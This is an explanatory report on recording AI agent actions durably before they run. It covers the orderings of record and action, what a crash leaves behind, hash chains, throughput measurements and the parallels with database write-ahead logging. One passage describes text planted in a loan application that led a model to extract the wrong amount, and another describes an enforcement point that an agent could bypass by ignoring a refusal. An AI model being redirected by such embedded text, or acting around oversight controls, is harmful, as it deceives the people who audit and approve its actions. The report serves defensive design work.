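# Writing the audit record before an AI agent acts: what it costs in throughput and how batching can keep or break the guarantee

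## What it means to record an action before it runs

Audit-before-execute is a design rule for systems that supervise AI agents. An agent's action may run only after there is a durable audit record of what the agent asked to do, what the supervising system decided and under which policy. Databases have followed a similar discipline for decades, and in 2026 several research prototypes applied it to agents. The rule slows agents down because every action has to wait for storage, and the delays add up when many agents work at once. Storing records in batches can recover some of that time, but whether a given way of batching keeps the guarantee depends on exactly what the guarantee is.

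An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts as well as writes. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to do something outside the model, such as run a database query or issue a refund. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. Somebody now has to work out what happened, whether it broke policy and who was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues believe those questions can't be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems.

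Systems that govern agents usually split the work between a decision point, which decides whether a tool call may run, and an enforcement point, which queries the decision point and then runs or blocks the call. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies one such system, Oathpost. Its decision point is a web service that returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL (a human has to agree first). Its enforcement point is a client library wrapped around each tool, so every call is checked before the tool does anything. Each audit record holds the call's input, the result of every policy rule, the policy version and an operation id, a unique number that ties the record to the request.

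### A refund without a record

Shaw illustrates the problem with a refund. An agent asks to refund 450 dollars. The decision point allows it, and the agent issues the refund. A moment later, the database that holds the audit records crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes, including the record of the refund. An auditor who later checks who authorized the payment finds no record and no sign that one is missing.

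The example is invented, though Shaw later produced the same outcome on purpose with a weakened database setting. In a case like this, the system may either write the record too late or write it in time but somewhere that a crash can wipe.

### Three orderings, and what a crash leaves behind

A system that writes the record after the action can include the outcome, such as the payment reference for a refund. But if the agent's process dies after sending the refund and before logging it, the money has moved and the log has no entry for it. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, points out that such a log is "silent or wrong exactly when it is needed", because the crash that caused the trouble also stopped the logging. The log can also have gaps without a crash. *Decision Records* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, observes that most deployed audit systems emit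 a record when something happens. A permission that nobody used therefore leaves no trace.

A system can instead write the record alongside the action. The decision point answers at once and hands the record to a background queue, which stores it shortly afterwards. A crash can then leave a refund with no record, a record with no refund, both or neither, depending on how far each got. Plenty of software works this way. Shaw notes that Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, keeps its decision logs in memory, uploads them periodically and drops the oldest entries when the buffer fills. This can be a sensible choice for a tool that only observes, but it can't guarantee that every action has a record.

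*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains why the order matters using three moments. A is when the system acknowledges its decision to the caller, W is when the record reaches the operating system's memory, and S is when a flush finishes (the operation that forces written data onto stable storage and waits for confirmation). If A comes before both W and S, a crash right after A leaves a released action and no evidence of it. A faster queue shortens the interval in which this can happen but doesn't eliminate it, and cryptography doesn't help because there is nothing yet to sign.

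The remaining option is to store the record first, wait for confirmation, and only then answer. If the crash comes before the record is stored, there is no record and no refund. If it comes after the record is stored but before the payment, the log holds an approved refund that never went out, which somebody may have to sort out. A payment without a record, the case that hurt the auditor, can't happen. Oathpost enforces this order by not building its response until the database has committed the record. If any step fails, it returns an error instead of a decision.

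### The rule as an implication

Written out, audit-before-execute is a one-way statement about each action *a*:

$$\text{ran}(a) \implies \text{a durable record approving } a \text{ existed before } a \text{ began}$$

Shaw's formal version splits the guarantee between the decision point and the enforcement point, either of which can break it alone. The decision point must ensure that if a client received a decision, the log holds exactly one record of it, with the same operation id and verdict the client got. The enforcement point must ensure that a call runs only if the client received an ALLOW. Together, these conditions mean that every call that ran has a recorded ALLOW. If the enforcement point runs calls whenever the answer is slow, as some products do by design, the guarantee fails even when the decision point works correctly.

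If every action is recorded before it runs, an action with no record didn't run. This inference is most of what an auditor gains from the rule. Under the other two orderings, a missing record is very little evidence that the action didn't run.

The converse does not hold. A record can exist for an action that never ran, and Shaw describes how this comes about:

- The database stored the record, but the decision point lost the connection before hearing so, and refused the call.
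- The decision point stored the record and then died, or the client gave up, before the answer arrived.
- The answer arrived after the client's two-second deadline, by which time a client set to refuse unanswered calls had refused this one.

Shaw counted these cases over 70 runs on one laptop, most of them with a deliberately injected fault such as a killed database or a frozen network. Of 155,946 requests, 1 was refused but recorded and 287 got no answer but were recorded. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of all those delivered, came late. The five runs without a fault produced no such cases, so these counts are a poor guide to normal operation. Better engineering can make these cases rarer but can't eliminate them, because the record is stored in one place and the answer delivered in another, and a failure can always occur between the two events.

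So "recorded" means "approved and recorded". To learn whether the action ran, a system needs a second entry. The entry written before the action is the intent record, and the one written afterwards, which says what happened, is the outcome record. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) lists the states the two records have to cover. A proposed action is either denied or admitted. An admitted action is then dispatched and ends up verified, failed or uncertain. A timeout after dispatch counts as uncertain until somebody checks the outside system itself, by a route that doesn't just repeat the first response. For the refund, that means looking up the payment with the payment provider. An intent record without an outcome record signals that somebody needs to make this check.

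### Durable against what?

Calling a record "durable" is meaningless without specifying which failure it must survive. The more severe the failure, the more work the system must do before the decision point can respond.

| Failure | Where the record must be before the answer |
|---|---|
| Process crash | Outside the crashed process, at least in the operating system's memory |
| Power cut | On stable storage, after a completed flush |
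| Lost machine | On stable storage on a second machine |
| Lost site | On stable storage in another location |

In its buffered mode, Beshane's prototype hands the record to the operating system and returns a signed receipt marked as not durable. In its two synchronised modes, it waits for a flush and marks the receipt as durable. Beshane notes that this claim still depends on the operating system, file system, storage controller and disk all behaving as documented. Arslan ran some tests inside Docker Desktop, a common tool for running software in containers, and warns that its virtual disk may confirm a flush that it never carried out. Shaw's database also ran under Docker Desktop, and Shaw killed the database process but never cut the power, so "durable" in those results means only that a record survives the death of the process.

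Losing a whole machine is harder to survive, because flushing a record to disk doesn't help if the disk is lost too. Arslan's system copies its log to a follower, and one drill killed the primary and promoted the follower. Service resumed in 185 milliseconds, but when the kill came during a stream of writes, the drill lost one acknowledged write in 40. Both processes ran on one computer, so the drill only simulated losing a machine. The same loss could also happen with separate machines, because the primary had confirmed a record that the follower didn't hold. Shaw, Arslan and Beshane all left the loss of a site untested.

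### Hash chains and the missing tail

Audit logs often come with a hash chain, and it's easy to assume that the chain would expose a lost record. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if the data changes at all. In a hash chain each record's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint of the record before it. Oathpost computes

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}\big(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{JCS}(e_i)\big), \qquad i = 1, 2, \dots, n$$

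where $e_i$ is the *i*-th record, JCS is a fixed way of writing it out so that equal records give equal bytes, $\|$ means joining the two pieces end to end, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The records also carry the numbers 1 to *n*. Each tenant, meaning each customer organisation, has its own chain.

If someone edits record 500 in a chain of 1,000, its hash no longer matches, and repairing that hash breaks record 501, and so on to the end. Deleting record 500 breaks the link and leaves a gap in the numbering. But if the refund is record 999 and a crash wipes out the last two records, records 1 to 998 still have consecutive numbers and correct hashes. A verifier correctly accepts them as a valid chain, because nothing in them shows that later records ever existed.

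Signing the records doesn't fix this. Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of evidence on a scale from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. The scale measures protection against later alteration, so a log with missing entries can still rank highest. After Arslan's failover drill, the log that had lost an acknowledged write still verified against the original writer's key.

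Detecting a missing tail requires something kept outside the log, such as a copy of the latest hash held by another party or the clients' own notes of the answers they received. Shaw used the clients' notes. Oathpost also periodically seals signed checkpoints over its chain, but in Shaw's exports up to several hundred of the newest records were not yet covered by a checkpoint. Those are the records a crash loses, so the chain can't replace the flush.

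### Two assumptions

The rule covers only actions that reach the control. Shaw and Beshane both assume that every governed call passes through it and leave others to measure whether that is true. The safety of this assumption depends a good deal on where the control is enforced. Arslan's system has two versions. In one, a proxy in front of the tool holds each call until the record is durable, so a refused call never reaches the tool. In the other, the agent's own program requests permission and is trusted to respect the answer. If a fault made that program ignore a refusal, the log would show the refusal, and only the payment system's books would show the payment.

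The rule also assumes that the record describes the action completely and truthfully. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned, which proves little more than that something happened. A complete record that is wrong is worse. Arslan ran fifty invented loan applications through a language model that extracted the amount from each. Text inside one application misled the model into reporting 4,000 euros instead of the 40,000 requested, and every check then used the 4,000 figure. A later step declined that application for another reason, but when Arslan replaced that step with one that approved everything, the system paid out 4,000 euros and its records showed no error.

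The approval can also belong to a different action. While designing that experiment, Arslan found that an earlier version of the system had attached approvals to an attempt and not to the proposal itself, so a person's approval of 100 could count for 1,000,000. The approval record was durable and came first, and the system had passed its own audit. Arslan has since tied each approval to the exact proposal the person was asked about, and "approving" in the implication above must mean approving that exact proposal.

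### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires logging, but it does not require the entry to be written before the action. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the text of the law, which requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. For remote biometric identification, the article also lists minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use. It does not specify whether an entry must come before or after the event, so its wording would allow the refund to be logged a second after it was made.

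The article also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, keeps Article 12's wording but postpones it, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include judging people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

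Shaw cites a draft technical standard that goes further and would require a record before execution for denied and high-risk actions. The draft is an individual submission to the IETF and is still a work in progress.

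## What one durable record costs, and the ceiling it sets

Storing a record before answering makes every action a little slower. It also limits how many actions a log can record each second, because the records in one chain must be written one after another. Shaw measured both effects in Oathpost, with the decision point, the database and the simulated clients all running on one Windows laptop. Beshane measured them in a much smaller program on an Apple M4 Pro computer. The disk accounts for only a small part of the added time in Oathpost, but almost all of it in Beshane's program.

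### One request through the decision point

When a request arrives, Oathpost's decision point works through seven steps:

1. It checks that it has the same version of the policy as the policy engine, Open Policy Agent.
2. It reads counters, such as how often the agent has called recently, from Redis, an in-memory data store.
3. It looks up the tool in PostgreSQL, the relational database that also holds the audit records.
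4. It evaluates the policy twice, once in Open Policy Agent and once in its own Python code, and returns an error if they disagree on any rule.
5. It checks delegated permissions, human approvals and budgets, and whether an operator has switched off the agent or the tool.
6. It appends the audit record to the tenant's hash chain and commits.
7. It builds the answer and sends it.

At 20 decisions a second, a light load for this system, half of the requests got an answer within 28 ms. The server spent an average of 28.6 ms on each decision. The append in step 6 took 12.9 ms, about 45% of that time, and the other steps took the remaining 15.7 ms (calculated). Calls that broke the policy, made under a role that Oathpost only observes, took about as long, with the append accounting for 13.0 of 29.2 ms.

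To append a record, Oathpost first locks the chain head, the database row that marks the newest record in the tenant's chain. It then checks that the new record isn't already there, so that a retry doesn't add it twice. It computes the record's hash using the previous record's hash, inserts the record, moves the chain head forward and commits. The commit returns only after PostgreSQL has flushed its write-ahead log, which it uses to recover after a crash. The lock lasts until then, so any other request to append to the same chain has to wait for the flush too.

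Oathpost needs the lock because each hash depends on the one before. Without the lock, two requests could both take record 500 as the newest and both try to write record 501. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), an unlocked file-based log lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote to it at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. A file lock, a single write per record and a flush reduced the loss to zero in every repetition, but each write then took roughly 4.5 times as long. The repair added the lock and the flush together, so that figure doesn't show how much either would slow writes alone.

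### Thirteen milliseconds under the lock

To see how fast one chain can grow, Shaw ran the append by itself, without the policy checks. Sixteen threads writing to one chain managed 77 records a second between them. Since only one append can hold the lock at a time, each must have held it for about a 77th of a second, or 13.0 ms. The general rule is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{t_{\text{held}}}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest number of records a chain can take per second and $t_{\text{held}}$ is the time, in seconds, for which each append holds the lock. Extra processors or threads don't raise this ceiling unless they shorten the time under the lock.

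Shaw then estimated how much of the 13.0 ms is spent waiting for the flush, using PostgreSQL's asynchronous commit setting, which lets a commit return before the flush has finished. The setting is unsuitable for an audit log because it can lose records in a crash. With it on, the chain took 96 records a second, so each append held the lock for about 10.4 ms. The flush therefore accounts for about 2.5 ms.

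The append also involves four round trips between the decision point and the database. One round trip for a trivial query took 1.11 ms, so four should take about 4.5 ms. That leaves about 6.0 ms unexplained after the flush and the round trips. Shaw suspects this time goes to preparing the record in Python, which includes putting it into its fixed format, validating it and hashing it, but did not time that work separately.

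| Part of the time under the lock | Time | How Shaw obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the flush | about 2.5 ms | Difference between two measured rates |
| Four round trips to the database | about 4.5 ms | Modelled from one measured round trip |
| Everything else | about 6.0 ms | What remains of the 13.0 ms |

On this laptop, a disk that flushed instantly would raise the ceiling by only about a quarter, from 77 to 96 records a second. Shaw suggests doing the locked work in one database call instead of four. Nobody has measured that change in Oathpost, but saving three trips of 1.11 ms each would raise the ceiling to a little over 100 records a second (calculated), and the record would still be durable before the answer.

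### What happens as the load rises

A system usually becomes unpleasant to use before its load reaches the ceiling. Shaw tested the whole decision point by sending requests at random moments, at a fixed average rate, whether or not the server was keeping up. Shaw timed each request from when it was due to be sent, so a stalled server showed up as long delays. In the results below, p50 is the median latency and p99 is the latency that 99 in 100 requests do not exceed.

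| Requests sent per second | Decisions completed per second | p50 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.6 | 28 ms | 57 ms |
| 40 | 40.2 | 30 ms | 189 ms |
| 60 | 59.6 | 35 ms | 142 ms |
| 80 | 80.5 | 69 ms | 983 ms |
| 100 | 87.5 | 580 ms | 1,734 ms |

These figures are medians over five repetitions, or four for the two highest rates. Starting at about 80 requests a second, the decision point rejected some requests with an error.

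Shaw's headline figure is the highest rate at which p99 stayed at or below 500 ms. The median was 58.5 decisions a second, but single repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 because p99 in one of them had already exceeded 500 ms at 40 requests a second, so 58.5 is best treated as a rough guide. At 58.5 decisions a second, the lock is busy about 76% of the time (calculated from 13.0 ms per record). Requests arriving at random sometimes bunch together, and the later ones in a bunch queue even though the lock is free about a quarter of the time.

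The 87.5 decisions a second in the last row is more than the 77 that the append reached alone, which shouldn't be possible if every append holds the lock for 13.0 ms. Shaw notes the excess but doesn't explain it. The laptop was in ordinary desktop use during the tests, so differences of this size may mean little. With asynchronous commit, the 500 ms figure was 59.6 decisions a second, well within the range of the durable runs.

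### More writers or more chains

Adding writers to one chain soon stops increasing throughput. Shaw ran the append operation by itself with 1, 4 and 16 threads, first with all threads sharing one chain and then with a separate chain for each thread.

| Threads and chains | Records per second | Median time for one append |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thread, 1 chain | 56 | 15.6 ms |
| 4 threads, 1 chain | 82 | 45.7 ms |
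| 16 threads, 1 chain | 77 | 196.3 ms |
| 4 threads, 4 chains | 196 | 19.9 ms |
| 16 threads, 16 chains | 215 | 71.1 ms |

Going from one thread to four helps somewhat, probably because one thread can work outside the lock while another holds it. Beyond four, the extra threads queue. With sixteen threads, each append waits for about fifteen others, so it should take about 16 × 13.0 ms = 208 ms, close to the measured 196.3 ms.

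Separate chains help because tenants don't wait for one another's locks. But sixteen chains handled only 2.8 times as many records as one, so the threads must have hit another limit that they all shared. The laptop's processor or its virtual machine seems a more likely limit than the flush, because the sixteen chains also reached 215 records a second with asynchronous commit.

The whole decision point behaved in much the same way. With 100 simulated agents spread over four tenants, each with its own copy of the decision point, the system completed 273.6 decisions a second, about 3.1 times the best figure for one tenant. Its slowest response times were erratic. In two of the five repetitions, p99 exceeded 500 ms at every load level, and in all five it was higher at 80 and 160 requests a second than at 240. Shaw could not explain why. All four copies shared one laptop with the load generator,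 so four separate machines would probably do better.

### A slow link to the database

Each append makes four round trips to the database while holding the lock, so any delay on that link is added four times. Shaw put a relay between the decision point and PostgreSQL that delayed all traffic by 50 ms in each direction. This added 100 ms to each round trip, so each append held the lock for at least 0.4 seconds, and the chain could take at most 2.5 records a second (modelled). With 30 requests arriving a second, clients received 1.09 decisions a second (measured). With a delay of 250 ms each way, the modelled limit was 0.5 a second and the measured rate was 0.12. The measured rates were below the modelled limits partly because requests timed out after waiting two seconds for the lock.

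Those delays are extreme, but a decision point and a database in different data centres could easily be a few milliseconds apart. Shaw calculates that an extra 3 ms per trip would add 12 ms to the 13.0 ms each record takes, roughly halving the ceiling to about 40 records a second. Someone could cause this slowdown by moving the database to a safer location, and never connect it with the audit log.

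### When the flush is nearly everything

Beshane's prototype does far less work per record. It is a single Rust program that checks each request against a simple text-matching policy and appends a signed record to a local file, with no database or network. One lock covers both numbering the records and flushing them. Beshane timed the policy check alone, with a buffered record, and with a record flushed in each of the two ways the prototype supports.

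| Mode | Median latency | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, buffered | 0.142 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, data flush | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Signed record, full flush | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Flushing every record cut throughput to less than a hundredth of the buffered rate. The tests used four threads and 2,048-byte prompts, and each figure is the median of 20 runs of 1,000 requests.

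More threads didn't help either. The prototype handled about 243 flushed records a second with one, four or eight threads, while the median wait grew from about 4 ms to 16 and then 32. Each thread sent its next request as soon as the last one was answered, so with eight threads there were always eight requests in progress. At 243 records a second, eight requests take about 33 ms (calculated), close to the 32 ms that Beshane measured. The prototype can spread its records over several files, but this doesn't raise the ceiling because each record still gets its number under a single lock.

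The rule from Oathpost also fits these results. A ceiling of 243 records a second means each record holds the lock for about 4.1 ms (calculated). With one thread and no flush, the prototype handled 30,884 requests a second, or about 0.03 ms each (calculated). The flush must therefore take up around 99% of the time under the lock, compared with about 19% in Oathpost.

The two flush times are similar, at about 4 ms in Beshane's prototype and 2.5 ms in Shaw's Oathpost. The disagreement comes from the other work done under the lock, which takes about 10.4 ms in Oathpost and 0.03 ms in Beshane's prototype. Oathpost's database ran in a virtual machine, and each append crossed into it four times and waited for Python code. A faster disk would make appends much faster in Beshane's prototype but would help Oathpost little until the rest of its append was shortened.

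A third system, described in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), falls between them. It stores agents' memories and checks each write against governance rules. A write takes 11.00 ms at the median, of which three steps of an encrypted write-ahead journal take 7.73 ms, or 70% (calculated). The two governance checks together take 0.044 ms. Results from all three systems suggest that storing a record takes much longer than a simple rule check, though the disk's share of that time depends on the design.

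Neither Shaw nor Beshane measured the usual alternative, a system that answers first and writes the record afterwards, so it is hard to say how much audit-before-execute slows a system compared with ordinary logging. Even with asynchronous commit, Oathpost makes all four trips to the database before it answers, and Beshane's buffered mode still writes the record first. For Oathpost at light load, taking the append out of the path would save at most 12.9 ms per decision, and the work would still have to happen in the background. Each study also used only one machine. Shaw's had no real network, and Beshane tested only one simple policy, so neither ceiling is a reliable basis for planning another system's capacity.

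### Flushes on other disks

How long a flush takes depends heavily on whether the drive has power-loss protection. Drives keep recently written data in fast memory that normally loses its contents when the power fails. A protected drive has capacitors that keep it running long enough to save that data, so it can confirm a write almost at once. *High-Performance DBMSs with io_uring* (2025) found that data-centre drives with protection confirm durable writes in microseconds, while consumer drives take milliseconds.

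A drive's age also affects how long a flush takes. *1.5 Million Messages Per Second on 3 Machines* (2026) reports on Apache Pulsar, a messaging system that also has to flush each message to a journal before acknowledging it. The flush took 5.1 ms at the median on the drives in production and 0.02 ms on a new NVMe drive (the current standard for fast solid-state storage). On an NVMe drive at 119% of its rated lifetime, it took between 2.65 and 6.61 ms. An audit log that is fast when installed could therefore have a much lower throughput ceiling a few years later.

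A fast flush can also fail to make data durable. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes a 2022 test in which consumer drives from SK Hynix and Sabrent lost data in a power cut even though the flush had completed. Drives from Samsung and Western Digital kept their data, a difference the paper attributes to protective capacitors. The paper also describes how PostgreSQL could retry a failed flush on Linux and get a success result even though the data had never reached the disk. Since version 12, PostgreSQL has stopped with an error instead of retrying.

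For reference, Shaw also appended the same record to an ordinary file on the laptop's own disk, outside the virtual machine, and flushed it. This took 0.09 ms at the median, far below the milliseconds that *High-Performance DBMSs with io_uring* found for consumer drives. The drive may be fast, or it may have confirmed writes that a power cut would have erased.

### Cloud disks and second locations

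The fast local drive in a rented cloud machine isn't a safe place for the only copy of a log, because its contents can disappear with the machine. Providers also offer network disks, which a customer can attach to another machine after a failure. Kuschewski, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BTRLog*, measured small writes to network disks at 0.311 ms on Amazon's cloud, 0.453 ms on Google's and 0.776 ms on Microsoft's. A write to a local drive on Amazon took about 0.035 ms. *The Unwritten Contract of Cloud-based Elastic Solid-State Drives* (2025) found a wider gap, with network disks tens to a hundred times slower than a local drive when writes are small or few are in progress at once, as happens when a chain flushes one short record at a time.

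A log can also keep copies on several machines. BTRLog, the logging service that Kuschewski and colleagues built, sends each record to three machines and counts it as stored once two have written it to their own drives. Within one availability zone (one or more data centres whose power failures or floods don't affect other zones), storing a record took 0.070 ms at best, which is faster than Amazon's network disk. Between zones of the same region, the network delay alone was 0.27 to 0.54 ms. With its machines in different zones, BTRLog took about 12% longer than Amazon's network disk does within a single zone. The traffic itself costs only about two dollars for every 100 million one-kilobyte records copied to another zone.

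A record that must survive the loss of a whole region takes longer to confirm because a copy has to be stored far away. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a site 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 ms (calculated). A chain that waited for this confirmation before starting each new record could not exceed 100 records a second, however fast the disks were.

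The table lists the throughput ceilings calculated from these latencies, on the unrealistic assumption that an append does nothing while holding the lock except wait for storage.

| Where the record goes | Latency | Ceiling for one chain, records per second |
|---|---|---|
| New NVMe drive | 0.02 ms | 50,000 |
| Local drive in Amazon's cloud | 0.035 ms | 29,000 |
| BTRLog, one zone | 0.070 ms | 14,000 |
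| Network disk, Amazon | 0.311 ms | 3,200 |
| Network disk, Google | 0.453 ms | 2,200 |
| Network disk, Microsoft | 0.776 ms | 1,300 |
| Worn NVMe drive | 2.65–6.61 ms | 150–380 |
| Production drives in the Pulsar study | 5.1 ms | 200 |
| Second region, 1,000 km away | at least 10 ms | at most 100 |

Cloud object storage, which holds whole files and is cheap for archives, takes tens of milliseconds per write, according to Kuschewski and colleagues. BTRLog therefore acknowledges records first, then moves them there in large blocks.

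How much this matters again depends on what else happens under the lock. If Oathpost had to wait another 0.5 ms for a copy in a second zone, its ceiling would fall from 77 records a second to about 74 (calculated). The same wait would cut the ceiling of a lean design on a local drive from 29,000 records a second to under 2,000.

### Why some reported overheads are so low

Many papers on agent oversight report delays far below Oathpost's, but their figures may not include waiting for storage. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that inspects tool calls before they run and keeps a signed, hash-chained log. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added 8.3 ms at the median and 23.1 ms at p99. The paper lists this time as covering text extraction from the call, a web request, risk classification and applying the policy. Storing the record isn't on the list, so the 8.3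 ms is the delay from checking a call and can't be used to estimate the delay from recording it durably.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports about 0.048 ms per record on one Apple computer. The same records took 0.006 ms without the hash chain, so hashing accounts for most of the time. The paper describes appending each record to a store but doesn't describe flushing it to disk. The design aims to protect the records it receives and explicitly doesn't guarantee that every action gets a record, so it has less reason to wait for the disk.

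The audit log in Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents is about as fast. Its *Governance Overhead Benchmark* reports 0.047 ms for one write and attributes that time to hashing. The toolkit's tutorial, *04 audit and compliance*, begins by creating the log in memory. If the benchmark did the same, which seems likely, a crash would erase every record it timed.

The clearest comparison comes from *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026), which timed the same kind of audit write in two places. In a test program that kept everything in memory, a write took 0.039 to 0.056 ms. In a product that wrote to a database, it took 6.3 ms in one type of task and 8.9 ms in another, more than a hundred times as long. The product samples were small, at 20 and 11 writes, and Xi's term for them, "database-backed", leaves it unclear whether each write waited for a flush.

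At the other extreme, *CATP* (2026) describes a control that checks the tool calls of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on the user's own computer. For each call, it saves a copy of the action in a separate file, flushes the file and its directory, and then appends and flushes an audit record. These steps, plus loading and applying the policy, add about 85 ms per call, and the control handles about 4.3 calls a second. Much of the remaining time per call is spent running the command, which takes around 140 ms even without a policy (calculated).

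| System | Reported time | What it covers | Does it wait for durable storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | 0.047 ms | Hashing and writing a record | Probably not |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 0.048 ms | Formatting, hashing and appending a record | They describe no flush |
| Xi, test program | 0.039–0.056 ms | Audit write in memory | No |
| Xi, product | 6.3–8.9 ms | Audit write to a database | Unclear |
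| Yuan and colleagues | 8.3 ms | Inspecting the call and applying policy | Not in the listed time |
| Beshane, one thread | about 4 ms | Policy check and flushed record | Yes |
| *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* | 11.0 ms | Governed memory write | Yes |
| Shaw | 12.9 ms (mean) | Append to the chain | Yes |
| *CATP* | 85 ms | Policy, saved action and audit record | Yes |

These systems ran on different machines and did different jobs, so the table can't be used to rank them. But the times below a tenth of a millisecond all come from logs that apparently don't wait for a disk.

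Timings for a log held in memory can mislead when applied to a log that flushes every record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, compares 48 microseconds for logging with 8.3 ms for scanning and concludes that logging adds little delay, while scanning and model-based checks take most of the time. That is fair for a log in memory. When every record is flushed, the order can easily reverse, as it did in Beshane's prototype, where the policy check took under a microsecond and the flushed record took about 4 ms.

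Papers in this area also tend to compare the delay with the time an agent spends waiting for its language model. Yuan and colleagues put a typical model call at 1 to 30 seconds, and Xi found that all the controls together, including the audit writes, took less than 0.2% of the time in runs lasting about a minute. By that measure, even Oathpost's 12.9 ms is negligible for a single agent. But the comparison leaves out the queue that forms when many agents write to the same chain. Xi ran 50 crossings of the control at once and saw no slowdown, but each went through its own copy, so none had to wait for a shared log.

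## Write-ahead logging, and why an outside action is harder than a database change

Databases wait for flushes too, because they need a log on stable storage to repair their data after a crash. Audit-before-execute copies their practice of writing the record before making the change. Their repair methods are harder to reuse because they rely on the database controlling everything it changes, whereas a refund or an email ends up in somebody else's system.

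### The write-ahead rule

A database stores its data in fixed-size blocks called pages. It reads a page into memory, changes it there and writes it back to disk later. It groups related changes into a transaction, such as taking 450 dollars from one account and adding them to another. If a crash happens when only one of the two changes has reached disk, the other is lost and the accounts' combined balance is wrong.

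Mohan, Haderle and colleagues (1992), in *ARIES*, describe a recovery method developed at IBM that prevents this with a write-ahead log. It follows two rules:

1. Before a changed page may overwrite the old version on disk, the log records needed to undo the change must be on stable storage.
2. Before a transaction counts as committed, all of its log records must be on stable storage, including the one that marks the commit.

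The first rule lets the database undo the changes of a transaction that never finished. The second lets it restore the changes of one that did, even if the changed pages hadn't reached the disk. Neither rule requires a flush for every log record, so records can collect in memory. When a transaction commits, the database forces the log to disk up to a given point.

Each log record has a log sequence number (LSN), and each page carries the LSN of its latest change. After a crash, ARIES reads the log in three passes. The analysis pass starts from the last checkpoint, a periodic summary of open transactions and changed pages, and identifies which transactions were unfinished. The redo pass repeats every logged change that is missing from the disk, including those of unfinished transactions. The undo pass then works backwards through the log and reverses the changes made by the unfinished transactions.

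The redo pass uses the LSN on each page to determine whether a logged change reached disk. Suppose log record 101 describes a change to some page. If the page on disk carries LSN 90, the change is missing and recovery makes it again. If the page carries 101 or higher, the change is already present and recovery skips it. ARIES also logs each reversal, so a second crash during recovery doesn't cause it to reverse the same change twice. Some earlier systems did reverse changes twice, which Mohan and colleagues say caused severe problems for customers.

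### What carries over to agents

In audit-before-execute, the intent record corresponds to the log record and the refund corresponds to the page write. Oathpost also follows the second rule directly, because it responds only after PostgreSQL has committed the audit record.

A database can delay its page writes for a long time. Mohan and colleagues expected that writing a page would very rarely force a log flush, because an earlier commit would usually have flushed the relevant records already. An agent normally issues a refund right after writing its intent record, so each action has to wait for a flush.

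Recovery differs more, because a payment provider's ledger doesn't carry LSNs from the agent's log, so recovery can't use a comparison like the one between 90 and 101. Once an email has arrived, nobody can restore the recipient's inbox to its earlier state. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent's action may be code the model has just written, for which nobody has defined an undo or a redo.

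ARIES already handles one operation of this kind, file deletion. Undoing a deletion would require logging the file's entire contents, so ARIES logs the deletion as a pending action and carries it out only once the transaction is certain to commit. Several agent systems treat payments and emails in much the same way.

### Output commit

Distributed systems researchers call the general difficulty the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) covers systems that recover from a crash by returning to an earlier saved state. These systems can't roll back the outside world. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has dispensed. So before a system sends any output, it must make sure that it could recover the state from which the output is sent.

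Shaw quotes a warning in PostgreSQL's documentation against using asynchronous commit if a client "will take external actions" that depend on the database retaining the transaction.

Output commit requires more than audit-before-execute does. An audit record of the request and the decision can show who authorized a refund, but it isn't enough to restart the agent where it stopped, because a language model given the same question again may propose something else. Recovering the agent's state also requires saving the model's answers and the tools' results. Elnozahy and colleagues distinguish three ways of saving such unpredictable events. Pessimistic logging makes the program wait until each event is on stable storage before anyone else can see its effects. Optimistic logging stores events in the background, which is faster in normal running but complicates recovery. Causal logging balances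 the two, with low overhead in normal running and simpler recovery.

### Delaying only what outsiders can see

A program can keep running while its output waits for storage. Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2006), in *Rethink the Sync*, built a Linux file system around this idea, which they call external synchrony. When a program writes a file, the file system returns control before the data is on disk, and the operating system marks the program as depending on that write. If the program then sends something to the screen or the network, the operating system holds the output until the data is on disk. The same rule applies to any other program that reads the unsaved data.

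Held output also triggers an immediate flush, so nobody waits longer than necessary. Without output, the file system flushes every five seconds.

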